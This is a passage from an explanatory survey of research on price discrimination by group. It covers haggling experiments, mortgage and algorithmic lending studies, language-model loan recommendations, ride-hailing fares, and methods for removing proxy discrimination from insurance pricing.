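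Even that conclusion is open to doubt. Dealing by phone spares a prejudiced salesperson most of the contact with a buyer, and Autobytel encouraged its dealers to quote fixed prices and to pay staff by the number of sales. Its users had also chosen the service, and may have been keener bargainers than other buyers. When Scott Morton and colleagues tried to correct for that choice, they estimated an implausible 33 per cent discount for black buyers, because only 98 users came from heavily black neighbourhoods.

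An experiment can control the signal directly. Castillo, Petrie and colleagues (2013) did this in *Gender differences in bargaining outcomes*, using taxis in Lima. The taxis have no meters, so passengers agree a fare through the window before getting in. Six men and six women, dressed alike, asked the fare to a set destination and answered every price with the same low offer until the driver accepted it or drove away. This script shows the lowest fare at which a driver will take a given passenger, because the passenger's behaviour doesn't depend on the driver's earlier prices.

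In 1,090 negotiations, the drivers, all men, quoted higher opening fares to men than to women and rejected the same offer more often when it came from a man. Drivers may have thought men could pay more and held out for a higher fare. Or they may have preferred female passengers, or resented hard bargaining from another man.

To find out which, Castillo and colleagues ran a second experiment that used a habit of Lima's taxi drivers, who often queue behind a taxi that is negotiating in case the deal fails. Passengers asked the first driver for a price, visibly rejected it and then bargained with the driver behind. Someone in a hurry has more to lose by rejecting a taxi, so doing so signals a low willingness to pay. The first drivers again quoted men higher prices, but the second drivers quoted men and women the same prices and refused them equally often. Men were treated better by the second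 driver than by the first, while women's treatment did not change.

If the drivers had disliked male passengers, the gap should have appeared in the second taxi too. Prejudice could still explain the result if only the drivers in front were prejudiced. Castillo and colleagues found that this explanation and inference led to opposite predictions about how the gap should respond to market conditions, and that only the prediction from inference fitted the data. This is the clearest evidence from a field study that sellers were relying on inference. But the study covers short rides and men, a group that seldom features in complaints about discrimination, so little can be concluded from it about how a Chicago car dealer regards a black customer. Castillo and colleagues cite a similar result from the economist Uri Gneezy and co-authors, in which disabled drivers received worse treatment than others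 until they mentioned that they would look at other options.

List (2004), in *The nature and extent of discrimination in the marketplace*, combined several experiments in a sports card market, with more than 1,100 participants in total. Minority buyers and sellers received worse first and final offers than majority ones. A post on a collectors' forum, *Advice if you're buying or selling at the National*, reproduces average prices for one card, which match the overall averages that Castillo and colleagues cite from the study. Dealers' final offers to white men in their twenties were about $100 when the men were buying and $42 when they were selling. The figures were $104 and $34 for non-white men of the same age, and $107 and $35 for white men over 60. Dislike of another race can't explain why the older white men got worse offers than the younger ones.

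Slides from MIT's *Lecture 3 Discrimination in the Labor Market Part II Learning Models* describe two of List's further experiments. In one, dealers divided $5 between themselves and an anonymous person, knowing only the person's group. A dealer who disliked a group would presumably give it less. In the other, dealers bargained after learning that the experimenter had assigned each person's value for the card at random, so they could not infer it from the person's group. List concluded that the dealers' worse offers came from inference, not animus.

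Castillo and colleagues raise two doubts about this conclusion. Only 3 per cent of the negotiations ended in a trade, so it is unclear how hard the participants were trying. They also argue that a dealer who is generous in a quiet experiment may still act on an unconscious bias when hurried at a busy card show, so they preferred to test for prejudice inside the market they were studying.

### Does competition close the gap?

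Lima has about 200,000 taxis for 7.7 million people, and its drivers earn roughly the minimum wage, yet the price gap between men and women persisted. Stopping another taxi takes time, which gives each driver a little market power, so this result is consistent with the prediction that competition removes gaps based on willingness to pay.

Scott Morton and colleagues expected the premium that minority buyers pay for cars to be smaller where more dealers competed, but found it was larger. They suspected that their measure reflected high prices in city centres, where there are many dealers but black and Hispanic buyers pay more.

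Two studies of online sales examined how buyers responded to a seller's race. Doleac and Stein (2010) advertised iPods on local classified sites with a photograph of the product in a dark-skinned or a light-skinned hand. Black sellers received 13 per cent fewer responses and 17 per cent fewer offers, and the offers they received were 2 to 4 per cent lower. White sellers with a wrist tattoo fared about as badly, so buyers may have been judging whom to trust. The penalty was smaller in more competitive markets. In *Race effects on eBay*, however, baseball cards in a black seller's hand sold for about 20 per cent less, some 90 cents, even though eBay has many bidders. Neither study shows whether buyers acted on dislike or on guesses about the seller.

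### Becker's outcome test and its trap

Becker's test for prejudice in lending looks for higher profits on loans to the disliked group, and it doesn't need testers to pose as borrowers. It has to compare the least promising loans that the lender makes to each group.

Those loans are hard to find. Suppose a lender earns 10 on a repaid loan and loses 90 on a default. A loan then earns 9 on average if the applicant has a 99 per cent chance of repaying, 3 if the chance is 93 per cent, and 1 if it is 91 per cent. Two groups of 100 people apply.

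| Expected profit per loan | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 60 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 50 |
| 1 | 20 | 30 |

A lender with no prejudice accepts everyone and earns an average of 6.2 per loan from group A and 3.6 from group B. A lender with a discrimination coefficient of 2 against group B rejects that group's 30 weakest applicants, because the profit of 1 on each is less than the coefficient. Its average from group B rises to 4.7, still below 6.2. Someone comparing averages would conclude that both lenders were too generous to group B, although the first is neutral and the second is prejudiced against it.

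Only the returns on marginal loans show which lender is prejudiced. The neutral lender's weakest loans earn 1 in each group. The prejudiced lender's weakest loans earn 1 in group A and 3 in group B, and the difference of 2 is its discrimination coefficient. Averages can mislead because they mostly reflect borrowers well above the margin, which economists call the inframarginality problem.

One reply uses the fact that some loan officers are stricter than others. Suppose each officer at the prejudiced bank sees 100 randomly assigned applicants from each group. Lenient officers follow the rule above, and strict ones require 2 more in profit on every loan.

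1. For group A, the strict officers make 80 loans and earn 600. The lenient ones make 100 and earn 620, so the 20 extra loans earn 1 each.
2. For group B, the strict officers make 20 loans and earn 180. The lenient ones make 70 and earn 330, so the 50 extra loans earn 3 each.

Economists can use this comparison to recover the two margins without observing an applicant's true chance of repaying. They have applied the same idea to judges' bail decisions. The method works only if applicants are assigned to officers at random and strict officers rank applicants in the same order as lenient ones. An officer who is strict with the self-employed and lenient with the young would distort the result.

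A difference between groups in what marginal loans earn does not prove dislike. A lender who wrongly thinks group B repays less often will also turn down loans worth making and fail the test. An unprejudiced lender may fail it too if it can charge group B more because group B has few other places to borrow. The test can also pass a lender who treats people unequally. If group B does default more often and the lender uses group membership to predict this accurately, its marginal loans earn the same in both groups, even though it rejects some members of group B whose paperwork is identical to that of successful applicants in group A.

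### When inference rests on prejudice

Prejudice and inference are also less separate than the models suggest. A dealer's belief that women will overpay may arise because dealers in general look down on women. The National Research Council's *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) uses the term statistical discrimination only when beliefs match the real distributions of the groups, and holds that acting on stereotypes that come from prejudice is indistinguishable from explicit prejudice. The Lima experiments show that drivers believed men would pay more, but not whether this was statistical discrimination by that standard or a stereotype. To find out, researchers would have to measure what male and female passengers were willing to pay.

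## What do studies find when algorithms set the prices?

Software cannot dislike the people it quotes prices to, so a gap between groups in automated prices has to come from the software's data, its objective, or the behavior of sellers and customers. Researchers have looked for such gaps in mortgages, personal loans, test-preparation courses and ride-hailing, mostly using prices from 2009 to 2019. The lending studies are the most informative, because researchers can often measure the risk of default or rule it out as a cause.

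### Mortgages that carry the same risk

Two government-sponsored companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, guarantee lenders against default on a large share of American mortgages. They charge a fee based on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. When two borrowers match on both measures, credit risk cannot explain why one pays a higher rate. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, used this arrangement to compare the rates lenders charged Black and Latino borrowers with those they charged everyone else.

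The results of one study of mortgage lending changed between the working paper and the published version. NBER's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* (2019) summarises the working paper, in which Black and Latino borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more in interest on loans to buy a home and 3.6 more when refinancing. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the gap on purchase loans adds about $200 a year to the interest on a $250,000 loan. That gap was 5.3 basis points at fintech lenders, which process applications through online platforms. The working paper put the total cost to minority borrowers at $765 million a year, while the published version puts it at more than $450 million. The published version also finds that fintech lenders' gaps were similar to other lenders' on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans and smaller only on some loans insured by the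 Federal Housing Administration, so the early finding that algorithms discriminate less holds for only part of the market.

Bartlett and colleagues think the gap arises because some borrowers shop around less. Lenders may charge more where they face little competition, or may identify borrowers who are unlikely to compare offers. Morse called this "algorithmic strategic pricing" in Mortgage Professional America's *Black, Latino borrowers pay higher interest, study finds*. On this reading, the lender correctly infers that a borrower has poor alternatives, as the shops in Black's search model do, and profits by charging more.

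This interpretation is plausible, but the researchers did not see the lenders' software or its inputs. Traditional lenders produced a gap of about the same size, so the results do not show that algorithms created it.

Rejections seemed to fit Becker better. In the working paper, face-to-face lenders turned down minority applicants about 6 per cent more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders treated the two alike. Because a lender gives up profit by refusing a guaranteed loan, the gap suggests prejudice among loan officers. Later evidence makes this less certain. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) used confidential application data and found that observable risk factors explained most of the racial gap in denials. Unobserved factors explained at least part of the remaining 1 to 2 percentage points.

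### The same menu, different choices

A mortgage has two prices, the interest rate and the upfront payment. Borrowers can pay "discount points" upfront, each worth 1 per cent of the loan, to get a lower rate, or accept a higher rate in return for cash towards their closing costs. Bartlett and colleagues' data did not include these payments.

Suppose a lender offers everyone the same two options, a rate of 4 per cent with no cash or 4.25 per cent with cash. If half of white borrowers and 60 per cent of Black borrowers take the cash, the average rate for Black borrowers will be 2.5 basis points higher, even though the lender offered both groups the same terms.

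In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?*, Federal Reserve economists Bhutta and Hizmo (2020) matched records of FHA-insured home loans from 2014 and 2015 to data from a pricing platform that many lenders use, which gave the rate, points and fees for each loan. Black borrowers paid interest rates about 8 basis points higher than white borrowers, and Hispanic borrowers paid about 10 basis points more. Among borrowers with similar credit scores who used the same lender in the same place and week, the gap fell to 2 or 3 basis points. Black and Hispanic borrowers also paid fewer points, which offset the remaining gap in rates, and lenders offered all groups the same trade-off between points and rates. Fees did not differ by race or ethnicity.

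Lenders still earned slightly more from minority borrowers, including about $130 more per loan from Black borrowers. Investors who buy the loans pay extra for a higher rate, and lenders keep some of that extra money instead of passing it all to the borrower. This makes the high-rate option more profitable, and minority borrowers chose it more often. Economists would call this second-degree price discrimination. Bhutta and Hizmo could not rule out that lenders steered minority borrowers towards that option, but they thought differences in borrowers' need for cash were a more likely explanation, partly because the gaps were small.

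Their data also show that prices can vary widely without varying much by race. Among FHA loans with no points and the same maximum loan-to-value ratio, the borrower at the 90th percentile paid a rate 45 basis points higher than the borrower at the 10th, after adjustment for credit score, place and date. That is at least fifteen times the racial gap in rates.

Zhang and Willen (2021) argued in *Do Lenders Still Discriminate?* that both sides had measured the gap between minority and white borrowers badly. Minority borrowers may pay the same closing costs as white borrowers with the same rate, but a higher rate than white borrowers with the same closing costs. A researcher can therefore report discrimination or deny it depending on which comparison they choose.

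Zhang and Willen's alternative relies on the fact that if two people choose from the same menu, neither should end up with a loan that has both a higher rate and more points than the other's, because there would be no reason to choose it. They therefore searched for a way to pair each minority borrower's loan with a similar white borrower's loan so that neither loan in any pair was strictly worse than the other. If no such pairing exists, differences in taste cannot explain the data, and the two groups must have seen different menus. The pairing that comes closest gives a minimum estimate of the difference between the menus.

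They applied the method to loans from 2018 and 2019, comparing similar borrowers who used the same lender in the same county.

- On conforming loans, the kind that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy, Black borrowers would have accepted a rate at least 1.7 basis points higher in exchange for white borrowers' menus. For Hispanic borrowers the figure was 1.5.
- On FHA loans they detected no difference.

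This explains much of the disagreement, since Bartlett and colleagues' main evidence came from the first market and Bhutta and Hizmo's from the second. Differences in cost probably don't explain the remaining gap, because minority borrowers repay early less often, which probably makes their loans worth more to investors. The gap was concentrated among borrowers with larger down payments, and Zhang and Willen suggest that lenders offer discounts more readily to low-risk white borrowers who negotiate. If so, the gap comes from haggling and competition for customers, as it may have at Chicago's car dealers.

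*Racial Disparities in Conforming Mortgage Lending* (2025), which covers 29 million applications from 2018 to 2023, reports far larger gaps, but it is weaker evidence. At large banks, minority borrowers paid slightly lower rates than white borrowers. Relative to large banks, the gap between Black and white borrowers was about 16 basis points wider at fintech lenders and 28 wider at credit unions. The public records it uses omit credit scores, so some of the difference may reflect risk. The study also adjusts for points in a way that Zhang and Willen showed can mislead. Its ranking of lenders is still interesting because credit unions, which often rely on personal judgement, had a wider gap than online lenders.

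### A lender with no human in the loop

In most of these studies, it is unclear how much of the price a person set. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* by using records from an American fintech platform whose software approves and prices every loan. They studied 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019 and had all the variables the lender used to estimate risk. The software does not use race or sex, so they relied on the platform's estimates of both, based on borrowers' names and addresses.

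They used Becker's outcome test. Average profits are a better guide here than in the earlier lending example because this platform sets each borrower's rate according to risk. If its risk estimates are right and competition is strong, loans to every group should earn about the same.

Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3 and 8.8 per cent a year, while loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7 per cent. Loans to women earned 9.1 per cent and loans to men 8.3 per cent. Relative to their risk, women paid too much and Black borrowers paid too little.

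Coots and colleagues considered three explanations.

1. The lender might want a higher return on riskier loans. It does, but Black borrowers and men were among the riskiest groups, so this would have made their loans more profitable, not less.
2. Black borrowers and men might be better at shopping around and accept only good offers. A simulation in which every approved applicant took the first offer produced the same pattern.
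3. The software might misjudge risk. The platform would not share its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same variables. It underestimated how often Black borrowers defaulted and slightly overestimated how often women did.

The lender's own prices support the third explanation. Among borrowers who paid the same rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

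This is an unusual kind of mistaken inference. Phelps's employer can go wrong by holding a false belief about a group, but this software does not take groups into account. It treats the same financial record the same way for everyone, although the record seems to predict different things for different people. When Coots and colleagues added race and sex to their model, its errors disappeared. With that model, average rates would rise by 0.8 percentage points for Black borrowers and 0.3 for men, and the platform would approve fewer of both. US fair-lending law does not allow lenders to use such a model.

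One platform's loans from one year cannot show how common the problem is, though other researchers have found that standard credit scores make the same errors about Black borrowers and women. The test also misses discrimination in approvals, so a lender that turned away minority applicants at random and priced the remaining loans fairly would pass.

### Language models as loan officers

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also recommend prices, and the applicant's race may be part of their input. Donald Bowen and three co-authors took real mortgage applications, changed the applicant's race and credit score, and asked language models for recommendations. According to their abstract, reproduced in Consumer Law & Policy Blog's *Study finds large language models produce racial disparities in mortgage lending*, the models recommended more denials and higher rates for Black applicants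 than for otherwise identical white ones. According to *AI exhibits racial bias in mortgage underwriting decisions, researchers find* (2024), the researchers tested leading commercial models and thought that a simple change might remove much of the problem.

The design resembles the paired tests at car dealers, but a researcher can send a model the same application twice and change only one word, whereas no two human testers are identical. Like the paired tests, it shows that race changed the recommendation but not whether the model was, in effect, guessing at unobserved risk or reproducing hostility from the human-written text it learned from. These were also recommendations in an experiment, not rates that any lender charged, and developers have since replaced the models.

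### Prices that depend on place

Harvard students noticed that The Princeton Review's website asked for a ZIP code before quoting a price. Larson, Mattu and Angwin built on their work in *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, a study for the news organisation ProPublica. In July and August 2015 they collected the price of the company's top online tutoring package for every US ZIP code and found four prices, from $6,600 to $8,400.

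They then matched the prices to census data. Asian Americans were 1.8 times as likely as others to live where the company quoted one of the higher prices, and people in high-income areas were about twice as likely. Income did not account for the whole difference for Asian Americans, who were 2.2 times as likely as others to see a higher price in areas below the national median income and 1.4 times as likely in areas above it. Leaving out New York, where everyone saw the top price, did not change the findings much.

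The company attributed its prices to local costs and competition. Fortune (2015) also quotes it as saying that the expensive areas had more people who worked in finance. If demand from well-paid parents explains the prices, this is ordinary third-degree price discrimination with a side effect on Asian families. Costs may matter too, because tutors usually lived near their students, according to RealClearPolicy's *Why Asians Pay More for Test Prep* (2015). The article also argues that the system was not an algorithm, since it set prices for whole cities and regions. A table of four regional prices is far from machine learning, but the case shows that a seller can charge one ethnic group more on average with very little technology and without intending to. It does not show what any family paid, because ProPublica collected quotes, not sales.

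Ride-hailing fares are set by a more complicated system that responds to demand and the supply of drivers. Chicago began to require companies such as Uber and Lyft to publish trip records, and Pandey and Caliskan (2020), in *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy’s Price Discrimination Algorithms*, analysed 100 million trips from November 2018 to September 2019, of which about 68 million remained after they removed shared rides and incomplete records. They averaged the fare per mile in each census tract, an area of a few thousand people, and compared tracts where a given group's share of the population was above a cutoff with tracts where it was below. They repeated this for every possible cutoff and combined the results into one figure, measured in standard deviations. The figures below are for the tracts where trips ended. A positive number means a higher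 value where the group's share is larger, and an asterisk marks a difference that chance could easily explain.

| Group whose share is larger | Ride-hailing fare per mile | Ride-hailing time per mile | Taxi fare per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white residents | +0.32 | +0.31 | −0.07* |
| Residents below the poverty line | +0.28 | +0.25 | −0.05* |
| Residents over 40 | −0.69 | −0.70 | −0.52 |

Pandey and Caliskan call these gaps AI bias, by which they mean any difference in fares associated with a neighbourhood's population. The first two columns are almost identical. Uber charges for time as well as distance, so slow traffic could produce most of the pattern even if the software treated every neighbourhood the same. The taxi figures are evidence against this explanation, since taxi meters usually charge for slow traffic too. However, the taxi records were much less reliable, and some implied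 fares of over $1,000 a mile before Pandey and Caliskan removed the outliers. They also compared one characteristic at a time, so they did not hold trip time constant when they measured the effect of race.

A shortage of drivers might explain the higher fares in poor and non-white neighbourhoods. Demand does not, because these neighbourhoods had fewer trips per square metre. If drivers avoid an area, too few remain for the people who want a ride, and the software raises the price. Pandey and Caliskan cite an earlier experiment in which drivers in Boston cancelled on passengers with African-American names more than twice as often as on those with white-sounding names. A Chicago driver told them that low-income areas became more expensive after a company offered drivers bonuses to work elsewhere. Outsiders cannot check this explanation because the companies do not publish where they send drivers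 or how many requests go unanswered.

Fares per mile were higher in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents, but the trip records contain no information about the passengers, so they do not show whether non-white passengers paid more than white passengers on the same trip.

The Instacart tests reported in late 2025 showed that prices varied between people, but not whether they varied by race or sex. If the software assigned prices at random, every group would pay the same on average. To test for a gap between groups, a researcher would have to record each shopper's group and recruit enough shoppers to distinguish a gap from random variation. If prices typically vary by about 5 per cent around their average, a study would need roughly 400 shoppers from each group to have a good chance of detecting a gap of 1 per cent.

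### How the gap gets into the software

Other people's prejudice can still affect prices set by an algorithm. In GW Today's *Rideshare Users Pay More in Low-Income and Minority Neighborhoods*, Caliskan explains that algorithms trained on social data "end up learning the patterns of society". In Chicago, the pattern might be where drivers choose to go. If drivers avoided a neighborhood, the software would respond to the shortage in the same way whether the reason was traffic, fear of crime or prejudice, and passengers would pay higher fares. Becker's model of prejudiced workers has the same result, but here the company need not know about the prejudice.

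Prejudiced customers are harder to detect, because their effect may appear in sellers' earnings but not in prices. Suppose two Airbnb hosts have identical flats, and guests are as prejudiced against the second host as the buyers were against the disliked seller in the earlier example. A tool that learned from each host's own bookings would recommend the same prices as before, 60 and 55, and the hosts would make 16 and 12.25 per potential guest. A tool that pooled their bookings and ignored the hosts' identities would recommend 57.5 to both. The hosts would then make 15.94 and 12.19, so the earnings gap would still be 3.75.

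The second host might still benefit from the tool. If this host had guessed a price of 70 and was making 10, the recommendation would add more than 2 and narrow the gap in earnings. A host who never switched the tool on would gain nothing, so the tool's effect on a whole platform depends on which hosts use it.

Better data affects a price gap differently depending on whether the gap comes from error or from customers' demand or outside options. On the lending platform, a more accurate model would bring each group's rates closer to its costs. If Bartlett and colleagues are right, the mortgage lenders already profit from predicting who will not shop around, and more accurate predictions would let them charge those borrowers more.

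## Does hiding group membership from the algorithm equalise prices?

The simplest remedy for a price gap between groups is to remove group membership from the data. The American lending platform did this, but Coots and colleagues estimate that its software still charged women more than their risk justified. Removal appeals to regulators because they can check it by reading a list of variables, and because sellers need not ask customers about their race or sex. It also means that two people with the same record pay the same price. But Kallus points out that the groups' average prices can still differ, because their records differ.

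### One set of customers, four ways to price

Suppose an insurer's expected cost for a customer is

cost = 100 + 50x + 40g,

where x is 1 in one neighbourhood and 0 in another, and g is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else. The two groups are the same size. In group 1, 80 per cent of people live where x = 1, and in group 0, 20 per cent do. Insurers compete, so each customer pays the insurer's best estimate of their cost.

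| | Group 1, x = 1 | Group 1, x = 0 | Group 0, x = 1 | Group 0, x = 0 | Group 1 average | Group 0 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of customers | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% | | |
| Price with g known | 190 | 140 | 150 | 100 | 180 | 110 |
| Price with g deleted | 182 | 108 | 182 | 108 | 167.2 | 122.8 |
| Price with g averaged out | 170 | 120 | 170 | 120 | 160 | 130 |
| One price for all | 145 | 145 | 145 | 145 | 145 | 145 |

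Software that cannot see g sets prices from the average cost in each neighbourhood. Where x = 1, four in five customers belong to group 1, so the average cost is 150 + 0.8 × 40 = 182. Where x = 0, one in five does, so it is 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 108. Living where x = 1 now adds 74 to the price instead of 50. The extra 24, which is 40 × (0.8 − 0.2), arises because neighbourhood acts as a proxy for group membership.

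Deleting g narrows the gap between the groups' average prices from 70 to 44.4. Of the remaining gap, 30 comes from the neighbourhood's own effect on cost and 14.4 from its use as a proxy for group membership. Members of group 0 who live where x = 1 lose most. They pay 182, 32 more than they cost, because most of their neighbours belong to the other group.

All four versions raise 145 per customer if nobody leaves, but they differ in accuracy. The root-mean-square gap between a customer's price and expected cost is 16 with g deleted, 20 with g averaged out and 40 with one price for all. Any insurer that still used g could undercut the others for group 0, so the last three versions are sustainable under competition only if the rule applies to every insurer.

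### More data brings the gap back

Suppose the software also has data on a browsing habit that has no effect on claims but matches a customer's group nine times in ten, whatever the neighbourhood. With g deleted, the average prices become 174 and 116, so the gap grows from 44.4 to 58. If the data identified everyone's group perfectly, deleting g would change nothing and the gap would be 70 again.

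Prince and Schwarcz (2020) expect proxy discrimination to become a more basic challenge to the law as AI improves and datasets grow. Even if nobody looks for proxies, a model that predicts cost as well as possible will give weight to whatever stands in for the missing variable. Strack and Yang likewise expect a ban on the explicit use of a protected characteristic in personalised pricing to have little effect.

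Deleting group membership also narrows the price gap under value-based pricing. In the base example, the monopolist charged group A 60 and group B 50. Suppose it can no longer record the group, but 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B live in one neighbourhood. It would charge about 58 there and 52 in the other, so group A would pay 56.4 on average and group B 52.9. Deletion removes nearly two-thirds of the gap here because the neighbourhood is only a rough guide to the group and has no effect of its own on demand.

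### Estimating with the group, then averaging it out

An alternative is to include group membership in the data used to train the model, and leave it out only when the model sets prices. In the insurance case, this takes three steps.

1. Estimate the cost from x and g together, which gives the correct effects of 50 and 40.
2. For each neighbourhood, work out what a member of each group would cost there.
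3. Charge everyone in the neighbourhood the average of the two figures, weighted by each group's share of all customers.

Where x = 1, averaging out g gives a price of 0.5 × 190 + 0.5 × 150 = 170. Deleting g gives 0.8 × 190 + 0.2 × 150 = 182, with the groups' shares of that neighbourhood as weights. The methods differ only in these weights. In general, if μ(x, g) is the expected cost, the price after deletion is the sum of μ(x, g)P(g | x) over the groups. Averaging out replaces P(g | x) with P(g), so x no longer affects the price by predicting g.

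Economists and actuaries developed this method separately. Pope and Sydnor's *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011) proposed it as a way to remove proxy effects without banning contentious variables such as postcodes and credit scores. Banning x would leave a single price of 145 and double the typical error. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (2022), by Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, describes Pope and Sydnor's procedure as essentially the same as its own, and adds a justification from probability theory and a way to correct the total revenue.

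Lindholm and colleagues use native language and diabetes to explain which variables the method affects. If only people of one race speak a certain language, the language may predict claims just because it is a proxy for race, so a model that also includes race will give it little weight. Diabetes raises health costs whatever the patient's race, so it should stay in the model, but without the additional weight it gains from being more common in some groups.

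Their numerical example is a health insurer with 157 smokers and 432 non-smokers, in which women claim more often than men. Women make up 85 per cent of the smokers and 30 per cent of the non-smokers. If the insurer ignores sex, it expects 0.229 claims from each smoker. Averaging sex out lowers this to 0.200, because the first figure is partly due to most smokers being women. Women make 53.6 per cent of the claims, but they would pay 47.8 per cent of the total if the insurer ignored sex and 45.7 per cent if it averaged sex out.

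In this example the averaged-out prices cover only 110.77 of the 112 in claims. They fall short because smoking raises women's claims more than men's, whereas in the neighbourhood case x adds 50 for everyone. The insurer can recover the money by scaling up its prices or by weighting women at 48.3 per cent instead of their actual 44.8 per cent.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2024), in *What is fair?*, give a test for whether prices depend on proxies. Suppose a second insurer has the same costs and the same number of customers in each group and in each neighbourhood, but its groups are spread evenly between the neighbourhoods. If both insurers delete g, someone who lives where x = 1 pays 182 at the first and 170 at the second, even though only the mix of other customers differs. If both average g out, the price is 170 at each.

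### When the average gap grows

Removing proxy effects does not always help the group that pays more. Change the example so that membership of group 1 lowers the cost by 40:

cost = 100 + 50x − 40g.

When g is known, group 1 pays 100 on average and group 0 pays 110. Deleting g produces prices of 118 and 92 in the two neighbourhoods, so group 1 pays 112.8 on average and group 0 pays 97.2. Averaging g out raises group 1's average to 120 and lowers group 0's to 90, so group 1, which paid less when g was known, now pays a third more than group 0.

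The neighbourhood was a proxy here too, but it hid a difference instead of widening it. Lindholm and colleagues prove that, in general, avoiding proxy discrimination does not guarantee equal prices across groups, or vice versa. The women the lending platform overcharged were in a similar position to group 1.

### What happened when Europe barred sex from insurance

In 2011 the European Court of Justice ruled, in a case brought by the Belgian consumer association Test-Achats, that insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums. The rule covers new contracts concluded after 21 December 2012, according to the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA. It applies to all insurers and took effect for all of them at once, so none could lawfully win customers from the others by pricing by sex.

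Before the ban took effect, the consultancy Oxera forecast its consequences in a study for the industry. Insurance Europe's *Reaction to European gender ruling* reports that, on average, women's term life premiums could rise by 30 per cent or more and young women's motor premiums by at least 11 per cent, while men's income from annuities could fall by 5 per cent or more. In each market, the sex that cost insurers less would be worse off. Women live longer and so claim less often on life policies, men draw annuities for fewer years, and young women have cheaper accidents than young men.

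The first reported rise in motor insurance premiums was larger than the forecast. Canadian Underwriter's *Young female drivers in U.K. saw premiums rise 22%* (2013), published less than a month after the ban began, reported an average rise of 22.1 per cent, with women aged 17 to 19 paying £231 more. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the ban's effect from other changes, and early quotes may not last, but a rise for young women is what pooling the sexes would produce.

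It is harder to say whether insurers then recreated the price difference through proxies. Occupation is an obvious candidate, since men and women tend to do different jobs. Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance* reports that the ratings agency Fitch disagreed. Fitch argued that insurers can learn about a person's driving habits from their job, and that they had used occupation long before the ruling. Even if both points are true, occupation could still be a proxy, because a variable can predict claims in its own right and also stand in for sex, as diabetes can for race. The question is whether insurers gave occupation more weight once they could no longer use sex, as the neighbourhood's effect rose from 50 to 74. The motoring association's price index to which Fitch was responding suggested that they were giving more weight to factors such as occupation.

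### The method needs the data that the rule keeps out

An insurer can leave g out of its model without collecting it, but to average g out it must know g for the customers in its training data. Lindholm and colleagues conclude that pricing without proxy discrimination generally requires insurers to collect the protected characteristic. They call this a potential challenge for privacy and note that information on ethnicity in particular is often incomplete. Prince and Schwarcz's remedies include compulsory collection and disclosure of such data, and models that isolate the predictive power of permitted variables.

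Customers may distrust an insurer that asks their race, even if it does so to keep race from affecting prices. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) considers an insurer that holds the characteristic only in a form that protects privacy. Its approach is part of a wider literature on learning from deliberately noisy data. A simple example shows how this can work. Suppose a random device makes each customer report the wrong group one time in four. If 65 per cent of people where x = 1 report group 1, the insurer can work out that 80 per cent belong to it, because 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65, without knowing which group any particular customer is in. Customers gain nothing by lying, since the final price is the same for both groups.

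Segregation sets a harder limit, because the method has less data to work with where exclusion has been more complete. If everyone in group 1 lived where x = 1 and everyone in group 0 lived where x = 0, the records would show costs of 190 and 100, and no amount of data could show how much of the difference of 90 was due to neighbourhood and how much to group. Lindholm and colleagues give the example of a degree from a girls' college. An insurer has no data on men who hold one, so it must either drop the variable or assume that the degree affects men's claims as it affects women's.

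### Looking for proxies from outside

Pope and Sydnor's idea can also detect proxies. An auditor estimates the effect of a suspect variable first without group membership and then with it. If including group membership shrinks the effect, the variable was acting as a proxy for the group. On the insurer's claims records in the first example, the neighbourhood's effect would fall from 74 to 50.

Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, applied the test to car insurance quotes from 34 companies in Illinois. ProPublica had collected the quotes for one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit and no accidents. The average premium was $482 a year in the 104 zip codes where at least half of residents were not white and $356 in the 819 others. Premiums were therefore about 35 per cent higher in the minority zip codes, but the state's figure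 for average losses was only 12 per cent higher. After Huang and Hooker allowed for those losses and for whether the zip code was in Chicago, every company still charged more in the minority zip codes, by $34 to $158 a year.

They then measured how far the effect of the state's loss figure fell when they added the zip code's minority status. It fell by more than 10 per cent, their threshold for a substantial change, at 16 of the 34 companies. Under the usual formula, none of the changes would have been statistically significant. That formula treats the two estimates as independent, but both come from the same quotes, so their errors largely cancel in the difference between them. The corrected margin of error was 92 per cent smaller on average, and all 34 changes became significant.

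The statistical correction is valuable, but the result for the 16 companies calls for more caution. Huang and Hooker tested premiums, not claims. If an insurer in the first example deleted g and charged 108 and 182, the neighbourhood would explain its prices completely and adding g would change nothing, so the test would clear the insurer even though its prices rest on a proxy. In Illinois the effect changed because minority zip codes had higher premiums at the same level of measured losses, and also had higher losses. The second test therefore relies on the same premium gap as the first and is not separate evidence that a rating variable stands in for race.

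The gap could have innocent causes. The industry objected that the state's loss figure poorly reflects each insurer's risks, and the figure is from 2012 to 2014 while the premiums are from 2017. Huang and Hooker offer the data as an illustration, not a judgment of any company. Regulators can see the claims and every rating variable, so they could run the stronger version of the test.

Huang and Hooker cite research, some of it Huang's own, which finds that firms can undo the fairness of their cost estimates when they later adjust prices for demand. For example, an insurer might average g out of its cost estimates and then add a larger margin for customers who seldom switch insurers.

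### Where the permitted variable comes from

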